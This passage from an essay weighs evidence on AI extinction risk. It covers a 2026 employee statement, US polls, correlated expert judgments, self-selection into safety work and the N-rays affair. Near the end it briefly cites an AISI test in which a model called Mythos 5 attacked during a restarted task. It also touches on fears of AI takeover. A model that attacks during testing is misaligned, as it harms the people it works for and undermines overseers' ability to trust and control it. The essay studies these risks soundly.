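The concern has spread well beyond forums. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of leading AI companies, has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. That is about as many people as McAleese counted in the whole safety field a year earlier.

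The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down is a weaker request than asking anyone to slow down now.

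Their statement doesn't mention extinction, and signatories' comments beneath it give varied reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and writes that people must coordinate "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google argues that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it, a point that someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison could also make. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all 1,171 signatories expect a catastrophe.

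The 1,171 signatures also shouldn't be counted as independent judgments. Amodei was discussing superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, and signatories such as Jan Leike had worked on alignment for years. Many of the others share offices, hear the same internal news and read the same papers. Ahmed and colleagues could reasonably see the statement as the greatest success of the epistemic community they describe.

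But this reply weakens the charge that the community is fringe, because a network that includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI is at the centre of AI development, even if it is insular. Meta's signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", although the company's former chief AI scientist, LeCun, is among the best-known sceptics.

In September some of the industry's most powerful people went further. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) says they wanted to let government regulation catch up. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to agree might be harder than negotiating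 the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. An executive can therefore support a joint slowdown without expecting one soon. Because of the commercial motives discussed earlier, these statements are also weaker evidence than they would be from someone with nothing to sell.

### What the public wants and what it expects

Concern about AI extends beyond a small network to much of the American public. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

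A person can want human control of AI without expecting extinction. In an Associated Press story about the poll, which Fortune republished, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll that came closer to measuring fear of a takeover. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

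Other pollsters have asked directly about human survival. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune reports on a Public First poll for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure.

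| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
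| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The results run from 27% to 73%, partly because the questions set different standards. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and Public First let each person decide what "moderate" meant. Growing alarm doesn't explain the whole range, because The Argument's 27% is more recent than YouGov's 53%. The Argument polled registered voters, while YouGov polled adults in general, and the wording probably mattered too. The polls don't establish how many Americans expect extinction, but even the lowest figure is more than a quarter of registered voters.

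Most of those voters have other priorities. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. It is hard to know why. Some may feel there is nothing they can do, and others may have agreed with an alarming statement without much thought. Either way, advocates overstate these polls when they cite them as a demand for action on extinction.

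Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Similarly, researchers in the UCL survey named malicious use more often than existential risk. Yet 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so Americans are not simply taking the industry's word. Even so, about half of respondents in the Public First poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

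Opinion is beginning to follow party lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, so at least some people must be taking cues from politicians and media they trust.

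Politicians disagree about existential risk from AI. President Trump has dismissed warnings about it and opposes slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until the government introduces mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Elected officials rarely know more about AI than the specialists who advise them, so their statements mainly show that the subject has become respectable in politics.

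### From "few believe it" to "it is false"

The polls and surveys contradict the claim that only a few people take the danger seriously. Even if the claim were true, it would not be enough to show that the danger isn't real. A sceptic would also have to assume that more people who understood AI would have noticed a real danger.

The fact that few people share a concern is stronger evidence against it when the danger would be easy to see. If somebody says a building is on fire and two hundred people inside notice no heat or smoke, there is probably no fire. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can observe one and report that it is safe. In 1960 hardly anyone shared Wiener's fear, but hardly anyone had examined it either, so their silence was almost no evidence that he was wrong.

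Rejection by people who *have* examined an idea counts for more. Most ideas that specialists study and reject are wrong. There are exceptions, such as continental drift, which most geologists dismissed for decades, but advocates of false theories can cite that example too. If nearly all AI researchers had studied the arguments for existential risk and found them worthless, that would be a serious point against the arguments, but the surveys did not find this.

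### When agreement is evidence

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out why a group can be right more often than its individual members. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time. If they judge independently but are all badly informed, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

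Headcount therefore needs two conditions, some knowledge of the subject and some independence. Real people are neither perfectly independent nor perfect copies. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what their overlap costs. When *n* people estimate something and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is worth about as much as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. Here *r* is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. For a group of 1,171, the size of the July statement, the results are as follows.

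| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent people |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Nobody has measured *r* for AI company employees, but even a small correlation would greatly reduce the weight of their signatures. If it were 0.1, doubling the number of signatures would still leave the equivalent of about ten independent opinions. One well-informed opinion from outside the network could add more information than another thousand signatures from inside it.

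Some estimates of the risk already partly reflect other experts' opinions. Hinton's figure of 10–20%, for example, allows for other experts' doubts, so averaging it with those experts' estimates counts their opinions twice.

The same test applies to sceptics. Ball's essays rely on Mitchell, Bender and Stilgoe, so a reader who finds all four persuasive has read fewer than four independent arguments. Critics of AI companies also have their own conferences, institutes and favourite papers. Machine learning researchers in general learned from a fairly small number of laboratories and textbooks, and many work for, or hope to work for, the same few companies.

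Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces a podcast about the journal issue that published the studies by Ahmed and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres. It quotes the issue's editors, who complain that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, industry money distorts the published opinions of the experts whose indifference to existential risk sceptics cite. A reader who discounts the safety community's views because of its donors would then have a similar reason to discount computer scientists' published views.

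### Who chooses to study the danger

Surveys of safety specialists have another problem, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety work. Suppose that 10,000 researchers include 1,000 who consider the risk high and 9,000 who don't. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into safety work, the field gets 200 worried researchers and 90 unworried ones. A survey of that field will find that 69% of specialists consider the risk high, compared with 10% of all researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new.

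Self-selection could explain much of the difference between the median of 25% at February's meeting of AI safety leaders and the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in 2023. It doesn't show that the lower figures are closer to the truth. Cancer specialists worry more about moles than other people do, partly because they know more about them. If AI safety specialists became worried by studying the problem carefully, their estimates would deserve extra weight even though they chose to join the field.

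Selection affects the other side as well. A person who believes that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career improving it, so worried people may be underrepresented among AI researchers. People who write books or essays against "doomerism" are also self-selected. The views of employees at the leading companies are harder to interpret, because people who consider AI overhyped may never apply and people who consider it intolerably dangerous may leave, as Coxon did.

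This bias has less effect on opinions that go against a person's circle or expectations. Vermeer began his RAND study doubting that AI could cause extinction, and ended up thinking it immensely difficult but possible. Paul Christiano had long expected a manageable transition before he warned of a near-term loss of control. In the other direction, Katja Grace works at the center of the AI safety community and wrote one of the most thorough lists of gaps in its main argument. None of them is free of outside influence, but a desire to fit in probably doesn't explain what they wrote.

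### Suspicion and testing

A belief confined to one network deserves extra suspicion. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of scientists, nearly all of them in France, reported seeing its effects, while physicists elsewhere saw nothing. That pattern gave outsiders good reason to doubt the discovery. But the decisive evidence came when the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a necessary part of the apparatus in the dark, and Blondlot kept reporting the same results.

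How much the network matters for AI likewise depends on whether outsiders can check what its members say. Hubinger has not published a calculation for his estimate of more than 10%, so a reader has to ask whom he works with, what he reads and how his colleagues would react to a lower number. Those questions matter much less for AISI's test of Mythos 5. The researchers described how they restarted the task, what they told the model and how often it attacked, so another laboratory with access to the model could repeat the experiment.
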